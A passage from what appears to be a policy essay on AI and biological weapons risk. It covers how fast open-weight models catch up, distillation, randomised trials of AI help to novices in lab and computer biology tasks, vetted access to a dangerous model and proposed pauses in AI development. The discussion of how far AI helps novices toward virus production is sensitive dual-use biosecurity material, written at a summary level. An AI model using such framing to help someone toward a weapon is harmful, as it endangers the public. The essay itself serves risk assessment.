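| Defences ready after | Without a regime | With nine in ten kept out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4% | 0.4% |
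| 4 years | 35% | 4% |
| 5 years | 99% | 35% |
| 6 years | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The regime delays the risk by a year, so each figure in the last column equals the figure without the regime for the year before. If defences take five years, the delay lowers the risk from near certainty to about one in three. If they take six, it hardly lowers it. Nonproliferation and resilience are therefore more useful together than either is alone, because the delay helps only if someone finishes the defences in time.

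Tenfold growth is only an illustration, and it could not last, since it would make everyone on Earth capable within seven years. To find out how fast the number of capable actors is growing, we need to know how soon dangerous models become widely available and how much they help the people who get them.

### How quickly AI capability spreads

Some companies run their models only on their own servers, so they can refuse requests and close accounts. Others publish the weights, which anyone can then download and change. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that releasing a dangerous model this way creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall the copies.

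The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI models' general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, so the gap had not shrunk.

Open models are further behind at hacking, but that gap may be closing. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open models. The two groups use different tests, so the higher October figure does not mean the gap has widened again.

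AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which is the same idea as Toner's. The need for that time became clearer in April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A software company can fix many flaws in four to seven months, but a country could hardly replace its power grid's control systems in that time.

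Epoch AI's data also support Toner's point about cost. It estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored almost as well with about one eleventh of the training computation. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and the comparison leaves out the cost of research and staff. But even if the true ratio were only five, a rule that covered every model trained with at least as much computation as GPT-5 would not have covered Kimi K2.5.

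Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain part of that saving. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

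This question matters for the regime Hendrycks and his colleagues propose. Distillation requires a model's answers rather than its weights, so a company could guard the weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead. If the American official is right, companies could lengthen the buffer by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk. If Chinese developers would have found most of the savings anyway, detecting those customers would gain little time.

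All these gaps come from tests of general ability or hacking. Nobody has published an equally good estimate for biology, and a model that matches last spring's best model at programming may be better or worse than it at virology. The gaps also don't measure how many people could turn a model's advice into a working weapon.

### Trials with novices

METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A novice could therefore ask o3 for expert advice at any hour, but only a laboratory experiment could show whether the novice could use that advice at the bench.

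*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, whose result Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had no instructor or written procedure and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without their usual restrictions.

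Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6 percent). So few finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

The partial results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence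 than the main result.

If the estimate of 1.4 applied to whole attacks, mid-2025 AI would have increased the number of capable novices by about 40 percent, far less than tenfold. Under the formula, that would shorten the median time to catastrophe by less than a third. Participants became less convinced during the trial that AI was helping them, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

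In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Many people had taken it as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

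The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But choosing the pieces is purely computational. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect.

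*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that governments should not count on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, about 94 percent of the novices failed, even with a free laboratory and no need for secrecy. Yet five people with only the internet to help them finished within eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's histories concern the harder job of turning a pathogen into a reliable weapon, which the trial didn't test.

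AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI easily beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The table compares their trial and the laboratory trial with four trials of written planning or similar work. The research organisation RAND and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran three of those four, and Gupta and colleagues ran the other. The figures come from a comparison by Gupta and colleagues.

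| Trial | Participants | Work tested | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant improvement |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks | Mild improvement at most, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Planning | 2.53 times the score, with Claude Opus 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 teams | Planning | Below the study's danger threshold overall |
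| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant improvement |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from the last two results that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits the evidence, though the trials also differed in their models, tasks and length. Someone with a perfect plan may still fail at the lab work, so a fourfold gain in accuracy on digital tasks does not mean four times as many capable attackers.

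Companies are now running such trials before they release models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial had few participants, one of whom was an extreme outlier, and no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each release made attackers 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, every release would look harmless, but ten of them would multiply the chance of success by about 2.6.

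In its *System Card* (1 September 2026), Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company gives the public a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5.1, and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to users it has vetted.

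Toner supports this kind of temporary restriction, and the open-weight gap suggests how long it might last. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar general ability could be available to download without vetting between January and April 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a set of controls to remove most of the added risk of an epidemic, and one of these controls was keeping the most advanced models proprietary. Even if those models stay proprietary, less advanced open models could still be good enough to help an attacker. The other main control, screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still work after a model had spread, because even an attacker with excellent advice has to obtain physical materials.

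### Pausing AI development

Access controls begin once a dangerous model exists, but companies could also delay building it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement points out that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

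Anthropic did so anyway, on a small scale. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the main training run of its next model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run with better methods than it would have had in November.

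Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model may help develop the next one. In the same forecasting model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If that continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

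Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each day of waiting therefore adds more than two days of delay, whereas each day of the six-week training delay adds about an hour and a half, mainly because a waiting period applies to every new AI model while the training delay happens once. They explain that even the waiting period gains only months because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results and Lifland's depend on the same forecasting model, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

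A delay of a few days does very little to reduce misuse. In the example with tenfold growth, a three-day delay would lower the number of capable actors at any given time by about 2 percent. A company that pauses alone may even shorten the adaptation buffer. If the leading company stops for two months while open-weight developers continue, its four-month lead could shrink to two, and defenders would have less time to study the best model before similar ones became public.

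Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Monitoring such an agreement might be easier than stopping terrorists from obtaining AI, because the clusters that train frontier models are enormous and use a lot of power, as the old diffusion plants did. Toner is also more optimistic about controls aimed at these clusters. But as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, smaller clusters will be enough, and inspectors would then face the problem that centrifuges created for the IAEA.
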